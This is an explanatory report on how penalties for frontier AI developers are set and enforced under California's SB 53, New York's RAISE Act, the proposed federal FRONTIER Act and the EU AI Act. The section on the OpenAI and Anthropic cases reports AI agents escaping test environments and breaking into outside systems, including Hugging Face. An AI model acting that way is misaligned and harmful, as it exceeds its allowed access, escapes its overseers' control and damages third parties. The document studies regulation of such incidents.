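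### What the laws punish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and must also publish and follow a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon.

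Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer owes a civil penalty if it:

- fails to publish or send a required document
- makes a prohibited false or misleading statement
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- breaks its own framework.

The penalty depends on the violation's severity and can't exceed $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general may sue for it. The penalty section contains no minimum penalty, no formula like MSHA's points system and no explanation of how to count violations. It also puts no conditions on settlements, so the attorney general could accept any amount. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the penalty section doesn't cover them.

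New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The same four failures carry penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Again, only the attorney general can sue. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can separately fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file a statement identifying itself and its owners.

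A first finding of a violation matters, as it does at OSHA, because later violations carry a higher fine. A developer that settles its first case without a recorded violation can argue that its next violation is its first, which would lower the maximum fine by $2 million.

Illinois followed in July 2026, when its governor signed an audit law that Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). It is the only one of the three state laws that requires outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). An audit gives someone outside the government a duty to check whether a developer complies, though it doesn't itself impose a fine.

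The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026, and the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The table compares the penalties in the bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), with those in California and New York.

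| Penalty | What it punishes | Amount | Who can seek or impose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The four failures listed above | Up to $1m per violation | California attorney general |
| RAISE Act, main penalty | The same four failures | Up to $1m, then up to $3m | New York attorney general |
| RAISE Act, filing penalty | A missing or false disclosure statement | $1,000 a day | Department of Financial Services |
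| FRONTIER Act, main penalties | Breaches of the rules on frameworks, reports, audits and outside assessments | Up to $1m per violation per day | US attorney general and participating state attorneys general |
| FRONTIER Act, filing penalty | A missing or false disclosure statement, or an unpaid fee | $10,000 a day | US attorney general and participating state attorneys general |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Breaking an order to suspend or restrict a model | Up to $10m per violation per day | US attorney general only |

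Only the two filing penalties, including the daily fine for failing to register, have a fixed amount. A developer that ignores its own safety framework could in principle settle for as little as one dollar.

The FRONTIER Act has no rules on settlements either. In all three systems, whoever brings the case can normally negotiate a lower penalty, and no clause like the Mine Act's section 110(k) requires them to justify the reduction to a judge.

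Voters in California and New York elect the attorney general separately from the governor. A company that called the governor's office, as The Boring Company did in Nevada, would not reach anyone who could order the attorney general to drop a case. New York's filing penalty has less protection, because the governor appoints the head of the Department of Financial Services. Attorneys general still face political pressure, since they need votes and campaign money.

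### A 90 percent cut before the first violation

Both states cut their maximum fines before any company could break the rules. SB 53 once had a maximum of $10 million. In September 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, listed the reduction to $1 million among changes made "to address opposition concerns". The other changes included:

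- dropping independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million
- removing the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers
- limiting some types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

The analysis lists two groups that opposed the bill, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, and three more that would oppose it unless legislators amended it. It doesn't identify which of them asked for the lower fine. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, also attributed the law's weakening to technology industry lobbying.

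New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that cut both figures by 90 percent. The changes followed pressure from the technology industry, according to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Hochul's stated reason was that building on California's law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the final version.

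#### Whether alignment explains the cut

California and New York have good reason to use the same definitions and require the same reports, because a developer can then write one framework instead of two. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the required frameworks are now identical. This reason doesn't apply to the maximum fine, because the fine creates no paperwork and a company that obeys both laws pays neither state's fine.

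New York also kept a difference that does create extra work for developers, who must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours there but within 15 days in California. If Hochul had only wanted to simplify compliance, the deadline would have been a more obvious change than the fine. The argument for aligning the two laws also extended California's concession to New York, because $1 million had become the figure to match.

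A better defense of the cuts is that they may have helped the laws pass. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill by the same senator. A $1 million fine deters more than a $10 million fine if the larger one would have been vetoed. The published record doesn't show whether Newsom or Hochul would have signed bills with the higher fines.

These cuts don't meet this reference's definition of political override, because they apply to every company and came before any violation. They resemble OSHA's larger discounts of July 2025, but those cover millions of employers, while very few companies are large enough to face these AI penalties. With so few companies, a general rule can work almost like an individual favor.

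The cut was also deeper than the 67 percent overall reduction that the 2010 audit found in OSHA's fines, and settlements can still reduce what remains. If a developer then received the 36 percent reduction that OSHA gave the largest employers, a fine that could once have reached $10 million would be at most $640,000.

#### What $1 million means to a leading developer

Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in a securities filing of November 2. At that rate, about $128,000 a minute, the company takes in $1 million in just under eight minutes and the original $10 million in 78 minutes. For a developer just above the $500 million threshold, $1 million is about 17.5 hours of revenue.

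Even the original maximums would therefore have been small for the biggest developers. The fine alone is unlikely to make such a company delay a profitable model. An official finding that it broke its own safety promises could matter more to its customers and investors, so the decision to bring a case is more important than the size of the fine.

The FRONTIER Act's daily penalties would change this calculation. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, a fine of $1 million a day is about 0.5 percent of revenue while the violation lasts, and $10 million a day is about 5 percent. A 90-day violation could cost up to $90 million under the federal bill, but in California it might cost $1 million unless a court counted each day separately.

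### The allegations against OpenAI

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

In May, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document that SB 53 requires. The company committed to assessing each new model for risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each risk, it would assign the model a tier from one to three, and each tier would require particular safeguards.

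OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The safety documents for these models assigned no tiers and had no sections matching the four kinds of risk.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had evaluated the models under an older internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI said the newer document only explains how its existing practices fit specific legal requirements. In its evaluations, OpenAI did give Astra its highest rating for cyber risk, but the Midas Project points out that the older policy has no assessment for loss of control.

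#### How strong the case looks

OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of the risk assessments they carry out under their frameworks. OpenAI therefore seems to have either broken its framework by not making the assessments or left them out of its published reports. The law excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but the penalty section has no such exception for breaking a framework.

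OpenAI's best argument is probably that its framework allows the older evaluations to substitute for the new tiers. That argument depends on the framework's exact wording, and it is stronger for cyber risk, which both documents cover, than for loss of control. A court might also treat a missing label as a minor violation if the company had studied the danger and put suitable safeguards in place.

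The maximum fine depends on how a court counts violations. If each of the three model releases counted as one violation, the maximum would be $3 million, which a company with Anthropic's revenue would take in within 24 minutes. If each of the four missing tiers counted separately for each release, the 12 violations would carry a maximum of $12 million.

A fine in such a case would enforce the existing frameworks, but it might also lead other developers to weaken theirs. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, noted that SB 53 lets companies choose their own rules and then requires them to follow those rules. A developer that sees a rival fined for breaking a specific promise may therefore make its own promises vaguer.

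### When the only enforcer stays silent

Only California's attorney general can seek the penalty under SB 53, so the Midas Project cannot take its complaint to court, and neither can OpenAI's customers or competitors. District attorneys in California can bring many kinds of consumer-protection cases, but one who found these allegations convincing could only refer them to the attorney general.

An OSHA citation becomes a final finding if the company does nothing. SB 53 has no citations, so no finding exists until the attorney general sues and either wins or gets the company to accept a finding in a settlement. If the attorney general never sues, a developer can truthfully report that no authority has found it in violation.

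This also makes political interference much harder to detect. Nevada OSHA had citations to withdraw in the Boring Company case, but an official who wanted to protect an AI developer from SB 53 would have none. The loss would not show up in the surviving share S either.

The attorney general may have any of several innocent reasons for not acting. They may be investigating in private or negotiating a settlement, or may have concluded that the case is weak. The office may also lack staff who can assess a frontier model. Outsiders can't easily tell which reason applies, so inaction by itself is very weak evidence of favoritism.

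Outside groups also have little information of their own to judge by. SB 53 exempts incident reports, whistleblowers' reports and summaries of companies' internal risk assessments from California's public-records law. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, must publish an annual summary from January 2027, but the summary will include only anonymized, combined information. The Midas Project could make its complaint because OpenAI had published both its promise and its safety documents. If a company failed to report an internal incident, an outside group would probably never know.

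Other developers will still draw conclusions from what the attorney general does, much as employers reacted to OSHA's press releases about their neighbors. If a public, specific accusation brings no visible response for a long time, they may decide that a case is unlikely, which lowers the expected penalty whatever the maximum fine.

Having only one enforcer has advantages. Dozens of local prosecutors could interpret the same vague duty differently, and private lawsuits could force companies to reveal security information or settle weak claims. A statewide official can also build expertise that a county office could not afford. But these benefits depend on the official's willingness to act against companies that can spend heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, targeted Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress.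 It could also target a candidate for attorney general.

### More enforcers under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would let many enforcers seek most of its penalties. Any state attorney general could opt in to receive the companies' incident reports and then sue over violations under the federal law. A president who told the Justice Department to leave a favored developer alone could not give the same instruction to the attorney general of Texas or Massachusetts.

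The bill would also give states more information than they get from public documents. The largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would have to hire a licensed private assessor, who could refer violations of the assessment rules directly to the US attorney general and every participating state. States would get less help from people inside the companies, because the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected.

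#### How the Justice Department could stop a state's case

The bill gives the US attorney general priority over the states. Suppose a developer ignores its framework for 90 days and California wants to sue. California normally has to notify the Justice Department before it files. If the department sues first, California can't file while that case is pending. If California files first and the department then brings its own case over the same violations, the court must pause California's case until the federal one ends.

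The pause ends if the court dismisses the federal case "without a binding resolution on the merits". This protects California if the department sues and then drops the case. It may not help if the department settles the claims permanently for $100,000, because the developer would argue that the settlement is a binding resolution. The department could also keep California waiting for years by letting its case move slowly. The bill lets the department join a state's case but gives states no right to join the department's.

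This rule has a reasonable purpose, since a company shouldn't have to defend itself against several governments over one mistake. But it also means that an administration friendly to the company would have to take over a case to end it. That is more visible than declining to act, because the department would have to file a complaint describing the violations and then explain a small settlement to the press.

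#### Emergency orders and coverage

States would have no role in the bill's largest fines. The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and only the US attorney general could sue a company that disobeyed. The president can dismiss both officials. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding, so an administration could simply let one expire.

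However, an administration would find it hard to end an order quietly. The secretary would have to publish the written reasons for cancelling a final order, except for sensitive details. Congress would have to receive notice and the reason within seven days of any order lapsing or being cancelled. The bill has no similar requirement for dropping or settling an ordinary penalty case.

The secretary of commerce would appoint a new Under Secretary for AI Security without a Senate vote. This official could reduce the number of developers the law covers, without intervening in any case, by raising its computing, revenue and spending thresholds. The bill gives no power to lower them. Unlike OSHA's discounts, which changed overnight, a higher threshold would need public notice and comment and could not take effect for 180 days. It would apply only to later duties, so earlier violations would remain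 punishable.

### Preemption

A president cannot pardon a company for breaking a state law, but Congress can preempt that law, overriding it with federal law so that the state can no longer enforce it. Preemption would remove every affected state penalty at once and stop states from finding new violations of the preempted laws.

#### The December 2025 executive order

In December 2025, President Trump tried to restrict state AI laws without Congress. His executive order directed the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge those laws in court, and it threatened to cut states' federal broadband funding.

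An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. A judge would have to find that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and Congress has not passed a general AI safety statute that SB 53 could conflict with. The task force could argue that California is regulating business in other states. That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to California's rules on pork produced elsewhere.

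The threat to funding could work without a court victory, because legislators might weaken a law to keep the money. It did not stop Hochul from signing the RAISE Act later that month or Illinois from adopting its audit law the following July. The order may still have influenced the details of those laws or discouraged other states from passing their own.

#### How the federal bills treat state law

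The two sponsors of the FRONTIER Act first released a broader draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, in June 2026. It would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In their Bloomberg Government article, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the sponsors argued that the federal framework must be "durable enough to survive changes in Congress, administrations, and political priorities".

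The July bill covers fewer subjects but has no end date. States could not "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate how businesses use AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as examples of laws the clause is meant to cover.

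California and the developers could dispute the meaning of "new". California could argue that SB 53's duties are not new because they existed before the federal law. The developers would answer that the ban on enforcement must apply to existing laws, and they could cite the sponsors' summary as evidence of what Congress intended. The developers would probably have the stronger case.

The July text would also create a gap in enforcement. Its ban on state enforcement has no delayed start, so it would presumably apply as soon as the president signed the bill. Developers would then have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks and arrange their first audits. During that time, California could not enforce a developer's existing framework, and the developer might not yet have a federal one.

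Companies could also escape penalties for earlier violations, because the bill has no clause that preserves state cases over conduct from before it becomes law. If California sued OpenAI over the 2026 model releases and Congress then passed the bill, OpenAI could argue that the state no longer had the power to continue the case. Congress could fix both problems with a few lines of text, so they may be oversights rather than favors to the industry.

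Preemption would not necessarily weaken the penalties developers face, since the federal fines could be many times larger and California's attorney general could help enforce them. But the state would lose a penalty that the Justice Department can't take over. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress can't easily make up for that loss with a federal enforcer independent of the president.

In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked Senate leaders to set a federal minimum and let states go further. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the Senate's negotiators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were instead working on a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The negotiators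 had not published the text by mid-September.

The House proposals were still changing in November. Trahan released revisions to the FRONTIER Act on November 19, so the July clauses described here may change or be dropped. On the same day, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced a rival plan, the SAFE AI Act. Bills that Congress has not passed expire when its current term ends on January 3, 2027, two days after New York's law takes effect. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

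The possibility of preemption already gives a developer a reason to prolong any state case. Suppose a company expects to lose an SB 53 case and pay $1 million, but thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Congress will void the penalty first. Its expected fine falls to $700,000, and each year of delay gives Congress more time to act.

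## European AI fines and pressure from foreign governments

Congress could preempt a California fine, but it has no power over one from the European Union. The US government can still pressure European officials by threatening tariffs on EU exports. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models and also negotiates trade with the US. The same commissioners therefore have to weigh a fine on an American company against the cost of a trade dispute.

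The Commission has not yet fined anyone under the AI Act. It has fined several American technology companies under other laws since 2024, and journalists have reported that commissioners delayed some of those fines, or kept them low, to avoid angering President Trump.

### How the AI Act punishes developers

According to the European Commission, the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models apply to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, has had the power to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026.

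Under the penalty clause, which ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* reproduces, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently:

- breaks the Act's rules
- ignores a request for information, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer
- fails to take a measure that the Commission has requested
- refuses access to a model that the Commission wants to evaluate.

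The last three let the Commission punish a company for obstructing an investigation even if it never proves the original violation. Before August, the AI Office had to rely on persuasion. The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June, according to The Next Web.

The maximum fine is 3 percent of the developer's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure applies only to developers with turnover below €500 million. For larger developers, the maximum equals about 11 days of the previous year's turnover. If Anthropic sustained its third-quarter 2026 revenue rate for a full year, its turnover would be $68 billion and its maximum fine about $2 billion, or 2,000 times California's maximum for one violation.

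Anthropic's maximum would be lower for now, because the limit depends on revenue from an earlier year and the company is growing fast. If the relevant year is the one before the decision, delaying the case would raise the limit. But under the clause, the Commission only "may" impose a fine, and there is no minimum or formula, so it could choose a tiny fraction of the limit.

#### Where commissioners can delay or weaken a case

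In its latest case against Google, the Commission opened an investigation, sent the company its preliminary findings, let it examine the files and reply, and then decided. An AI case would probably follow a similar course:

| Step | What the Commission decides | How it could go easy on a company |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | Whom to ask, and whether the answers are good enough | Accept an incomplete answer |
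| Opening of proceedings | Whether and when to open a formal case | Wait for trade talks to end, or never open one |
| Requested measures | Which safeguards the company must add | Settle for weaker safeguards |
| Preliminary findings | Which violations to allege | Leave out the most serious one |
| Final decision | Whether to fine, how much, and when to announce it | Lower the amount or postpone the announcement |

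A fined company can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may "cancel, reduce or increase" the fine under *Article 101 Fines for providers of general purpose AI models*. This protects companies from excessive fines but does little to prevent political leniency. The court reviews decisions that set a fine, so it has no such decision to review when commissioners shelve a case, and a company has no reason to appeal a suspiciously low fine.

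Leniency is also harder to measure at the Commission than at OSHA. The Commission announces only the final fine, not a proposed one, so the surviving share S can't be calculated. If commissioners cut a fine in the last week before the announcement, the public learns of it only through a leak.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic cases

In summer 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during testing and broke into three outside organizations. The Commission was talking to both companies by July 31, two days before its enforcement powers began, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

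Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said in October that the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

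On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The Commission had not opened them by December 6. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

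#### Whether the research exemption applies

The AI Act exempts research activities, and both breaches happened during tests, so lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers them. Bloomberg's sources suggested getting around the exemption by treating the breaches as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

The companies could answer that a model in a test is not yet on the EU market, and that the exemption would mean little if the Commission could punish a failed experiment. The Commission could reply that both companies already sell advanced models in Europe and must address the risks of cyberattacks and loss of control. It could add that an experiment is no longer purely internal once the model breaks into someone else's computers. Its case would probably be stronger if the model was already on sale or closely related to one that was. A fine for misleading the AI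 Office might survive even if the tests were exempt.

This uncertainty also makes it harder to tell whether political pressure has worked. If the Commission drops the cases next year and cites the exemption, it could be applying the law correctly or using a plausible excuse to avoid a trade dispute. Nevada's withdrawal of the Boring Company citations raised the same problem. A published legal explanation from the Commission would help outsiders judge, especially if officials had written it before any tariff threat.

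### How earlier technology fines fared

#### Google's advertising business, 2025

The Commission began investigating Google's advertising services in 2021, suspecting a conflict of interest because Google worked for both sides of the market. It planned to announce a fine on September 1, 2025, but suspended the decision a few hours beforehand. Crofts, Vasant and Hirst (2025) reported in *Google’s adtech fine pulled at last minute over EU-US trade tensions*, for the regulatory news service MLex, that the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had objected.

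Šefčovič was waiting for the United States to keep a promise to cut its tariff on European cars from 27.5 to 15 percent. If it didn't, carmakers would owe an extra $500 million for August alone. At that rate, seven months of the higher tariff would cost them about $3.5 billion, as much as Google's fine.

Gail Slater, the head of antitrust at the US Justice Department, had also emailed Brussels that weekend to suggest a delay. Competition commissioner Teresa Ribera's staff refused. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's team then shelved the decision, according to Crofts, Hirst and colleagues (2025) in *EU’s retreat over Google fine sets dangerous precedent for antitrust enforcers*. Slater's email is weak evidence of an attempt to protect Google, because her department was suing the company over the same business. Justice Department sources said she wanted to coordinate the timing and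 keep antitrust cases out of the trade talks.

Dawn's *EU hits Google with 2.95bn euro fine despite Trump threats* reports that the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion four days later, before the US had lowered the car tariff. Trump threatened a trade investigation the same day. At the 5 percent discount rate used earlier, the four-day delay was worth about €1.6 million to Google, or 0.05 percent of the fine.

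Commissioners could also have softened the decision during those four days. Senior officials outside the competition team had worried about its severity as well as its timing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Adtech Fine Delayed as EU Frets Over Trump Backlash* (2025). The investigation had raised the possibility that Google would have to sell part of the business, and the final decision required it to take steps to end its conflicts of interest. Without the earlier draft, we can't tell whether the decision changed.

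MLex also described two earlier cases. In November 2024 Ribera's predecessor, Margrethe Vestager, fined Meta €798 million. She had reportedly set the amount low to avoid angering Trump, who had just won the US election. In early 2025 the Commission pulled fines against Apple and Meta as its trade negotiators were landing in Washington, then issued them a couple of weeks later. Ribera had publicly refused that February to delay the decisions (Meyer 2025, *Europe refuses to delay Meta and Apple antitrust decisions*).

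If MLex is right about the Meta fine, nobody in Washington had to ask for leniency. Vestager only had to expect a bad reaction.

#### X, December 2025

In early December 2025 the Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content. It found that some of X's practices deceived users. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer complained that the July trade deal had promised fair treatment for American digital companies. The US government interprets the deal as covering such fines, while the EU maintains that its digital rules were never part of the negotiations.

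Greer's office then threatened "fees or restrictions on foreign services". It named nine companies as examples, including Siemens, Spotify and the French AI developer Mistral, according to TechInformed's *U.S. threatens fees or restrictions on European service providers*. The Commission answered that its rules "apply equally and fairly to all companies". Šefčovič, who had objected to the timing of Google's fine three months earlier, now promised in an interview to "protect our tech sovereignty", according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc’s Tech Rules* (2025).

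The threats came after the fine, so they can't have reduced it, though officials may have expected them when they set it. EU officials also pointed out that they had begun delaying or easing some upcoming regulations, according to Semafor's *US ‘disappointed’ with EU over Big Tech treatment* (2025). Such changes may benefit a company more than a smaller fine would.

#### Google's search engine and app store, 2026

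The longest delay came under the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms treat competitors. The Commission opened two cases against Google on March 25, 2024, over favoring its own services in search results and stopping app developers from steering customers to cheaper offers. The law sets a 12-month timeline for such decisions, but the Commission took almost 28 months.

German media reported in spring 2026 that the investigators had finished and that von der Leyen had personally stopped a fine planned for March. heise's *Halt of Google fine* reports that, in response, 34 organizations signed a letter of protest and the European Parliament demanded that the Commission finish its cases without political considerations.

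On July 23, 2026, the Commission fined Google €890 million, with €460 million over search and €430 million over the app store. A senior EU official denied that the timing was related to tariffs. Ribera had called the cases complicated, and regulators had reportedly given Google more time to propose solutions (Kirkwood, 2026, *The High Stakes Behind the EU’s €890M Google DMA Fine*).

Google used the time to introduce new app-store fees, which took effect on June 30, and to start testing a different layout for search results. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) credits Google with "substantial progress" on search. These changes give the Commission an ordinary reason for both the delay and a moderate fine.

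The amount is hard to interpret because reports from the spring described the draft fine only roughly, as a billion euros or more. The final amount was 89 percent of the draft if the draft was €1 billion, but less than half if it was €2 billion. The fine for search was only 19 percent of Google's €2.42 billion fine in 2017 for favoring its own shopping service, but the Commission brought that case under a different law and over conduct that had lasted much longer.

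### Whether the pressure changed the fines

| Fine | Reported reason for caution | Reported delay | Final amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, November 2024 | Trump's election | None | €798m, reportedly set low |
| Apple and Meta, 2025 | Trade talks in Washington | A couple of weeks | No reported cut |
| Google advertising, September 2025 | Car tariffs | Four days | €2.95bn, earlier draft unknown |
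| X, December 2025 | Retaliation threatened afterwards | Unclear | €120m, earlier draft unknown |
| Google search and apps, July 2026 | Fear of Trump's reaction | About four months | €890m, possibly from a higher draft |

The Commission issued all of these fines, and each company received an official finding against it. That is a much better record than in Nevada or Indiana, where the state withdrew the whole case. The evidence that the fines were delayed is stronger than the evidence that they were reduced. Several news organizations reported the September 2025 suspension in detail, while the claims about amounts rest on unnamed sources and unpublished drafts.

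Some officials defend such delays, arguing that a fine can wait a week if announcing it today might cost carmakers hundreds of millions of dollars. This is a reasonable argument for the four-day delay, which did the public almost no harm. It is weaker for the four-month delay, because Google's competitors had to live with the violation in the meantime, and it doesn't justify permanently cutting a fine. Washington can learn from even a short delay that threats can work.

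The table also contains only cases that ended in a fine, so it omits any investigation that commissioners quietly decided not to open. Euronews (2026) reported in April that the EU had started to stress cooperation with the US over fines on technology companies, which could mean fewer new cases.

Publicity may have helped bring about the fines in both Google cases. Each time, someone leaked the delay, critics protested, and the fine followed. Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises its government on competition, warned in 2025 that antitrust was becoming a pawn in Trump's politics. We can't tell whether the fines would have come as soon without the protests.

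#### The charge of discrimination

American officials see the fines themselves as political. In USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026), Greer complained that the EU's fines on Google add up to more than 2 percent of the EU's budget. *Trump Admin Is Right to Use Section 301* (2026), from the think tank ITIF, calls them "resource-extractive".

Most of the biggest technology platforms are American and would pay most of the fines even under neutral rules, so large totals don't show discrimination. A better test is whether a European company that did the same thing would have received a lighter penalty. For AI, that comparison may eventually be possible with the French company Mistral. If one of its agents escaped during a test and the AI Office did not look into it, the American complaint would look much stronger.

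### Tariff threats and the AI investigations

The day after the July 2026 fine, Trump said that the US would investigate the EU under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets a president put tariffs on countries with unreasonable or discriminatory trade practices. He predicted "a substantial TARIFF" and said the fines "will be entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*), though he has no legal power to reverse them himself. The Commission welcomed talks but said it would preserve its regulatory "autonomy".

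The administration does not appear to have formally opened that investigation since. In November it proposed a 15 percent tariff on EU goods in a separate Section 301 case about excess manufacturing capacity, according to Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026). Comments are due on January 5, 2027. That case has no formal connection to technology fines, but in the same weeks the Commission will be deciding whether to open the OpenAI and Anthropic investigations, and Šefčovič or his colleagues could again argue for waiting.

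The sums involved are a reason for caution. Based on the carmakers' 2025 figures, four months of the extra tariff would cost them about $2 billion, as much as the largest fine Anthropic could face at its current revenue. The carmakers would pay this without having broken any rule, and their own governments strongly support them.

If the Commission postpones its decision to January, the delay alone will be weak evidence of political pressure, because the Commission received the companies' replies only recently and has a difficult legal question to answer. It would be much stronger evidence if the AI Office had recommended opening the cases and a commissioner with no responsibility for AI had then blocked them.

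## Rules that limit how far a fine can be cut

European commissioners can postpone or reduce an AI fine because the law sets a maximum and leaves the rest to their judgment. California's attorney general has much the same freedom under SB 53. Legislators could limit that freedom with several kinds of rule, most of which Congress has tried for mines or workplaces.

| Rule | Possible wording in an AI law | Loss it blocks |
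|---|---|---|
| Minimum fine | A developer that reports a critical safety incident late shall pay at least $600,000 | Token settlements |
| Discount cap | All reductions together may not exceed 40 percent of the starting amount | Discounts that pile up |
| Revenue-based fine | The fine shall be at least 0.1 percent of the developer's yearly revenue | Fines too small for a large company to notice |
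| Indexing | All amounts rise each January with consumer prices | Inflation |
| Settlement approval | No settlement or dismissal takes effect until a judge approves it in a published decision | Unexplained deals |
| Decision deadline | If the reviewing body has not ruled within a year, the finding takes effect and the developer may go to court | Stalled appeals |
| Escrow | A developer that contests a fine must first deposit the full amount | Late or missing payment |

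### Minimum fines

Congress added minimum fines to the Mine Act in June 2006, five months after the Sago explosion. The U.S. Code's *Mineral Lands and Mining* sets a minimum of $2,000 for an "unwarrantable failure", or $4,000 if the mine is already under a series of such orders. It also sets a minimum of $5,000 for failing to notify MSHA of a serious accident within 15 minutes. A company can still appeal, but a court that upholds the order must impose at least the minimum. According to the eCFR's *Unwarrantable failure and immediate notification* (2026), inflation adjustments have raised the $2,000 minimum to $3,022, only about 3 percent of the ordinary maximum.

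The minimums would limit only some of the reductions made in the Sago case, whose violations predated the new law. Claims Journal (2010) reports that a settlement cut the fines for 13 violations from just under $134,000 to $71,800 and removed the "unwarrantable failure" label from five. The judge also reduced the fines for the operator's delays in reporting the blast and calling for rescuers. Today he couldn't reduce a fine for late notification below the minimum. But he could still approve the removal of the five labels, and the $2,000 and $4,000 minimums would then no longer apply to those violations.

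A minimum fine is therefore safer if it depends on a fact, such as when a report arrived, than if it depends on how badly the company behaved. This approach would suit late incident reports in an AI law, though developers could still dispute when the reporting period began. Under the U.S. House bill text, the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour period begins when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

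#### The "flagrant" category

The 2006 law also created a category of "flagrant" violations, defined as reckless or repeated failures to make reasonable efforts to fix a known violation that caused, or could reasonably have been expected to cause, death or serious injury. Congress set a maximum fine of $220,000 for them but no minimum. The definition has proved hard to apply. National Law Review describes a judge who was so frustrated by MSHA's "vague and inconsistent criteria" for repeated flagrant violations that he wrote his own.

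In 2007 MSHA cited the American Coal Company for letting coal and coal dust build up at two places along its conveyor belts, and classified both violations as flagrant. It proposed fines of $179,300 for the first and $164,700 for the second. A judge upheld both flagrant labels but cut the fines, and after one round of appeals they were $101,475 and $112,380. The company appealed the second again. The Labor Department then agreed to remove the second flagrant label and reduce that fine to $11,307, or 7 percent of the proposed amount. In return, the company would stop contesting the first.

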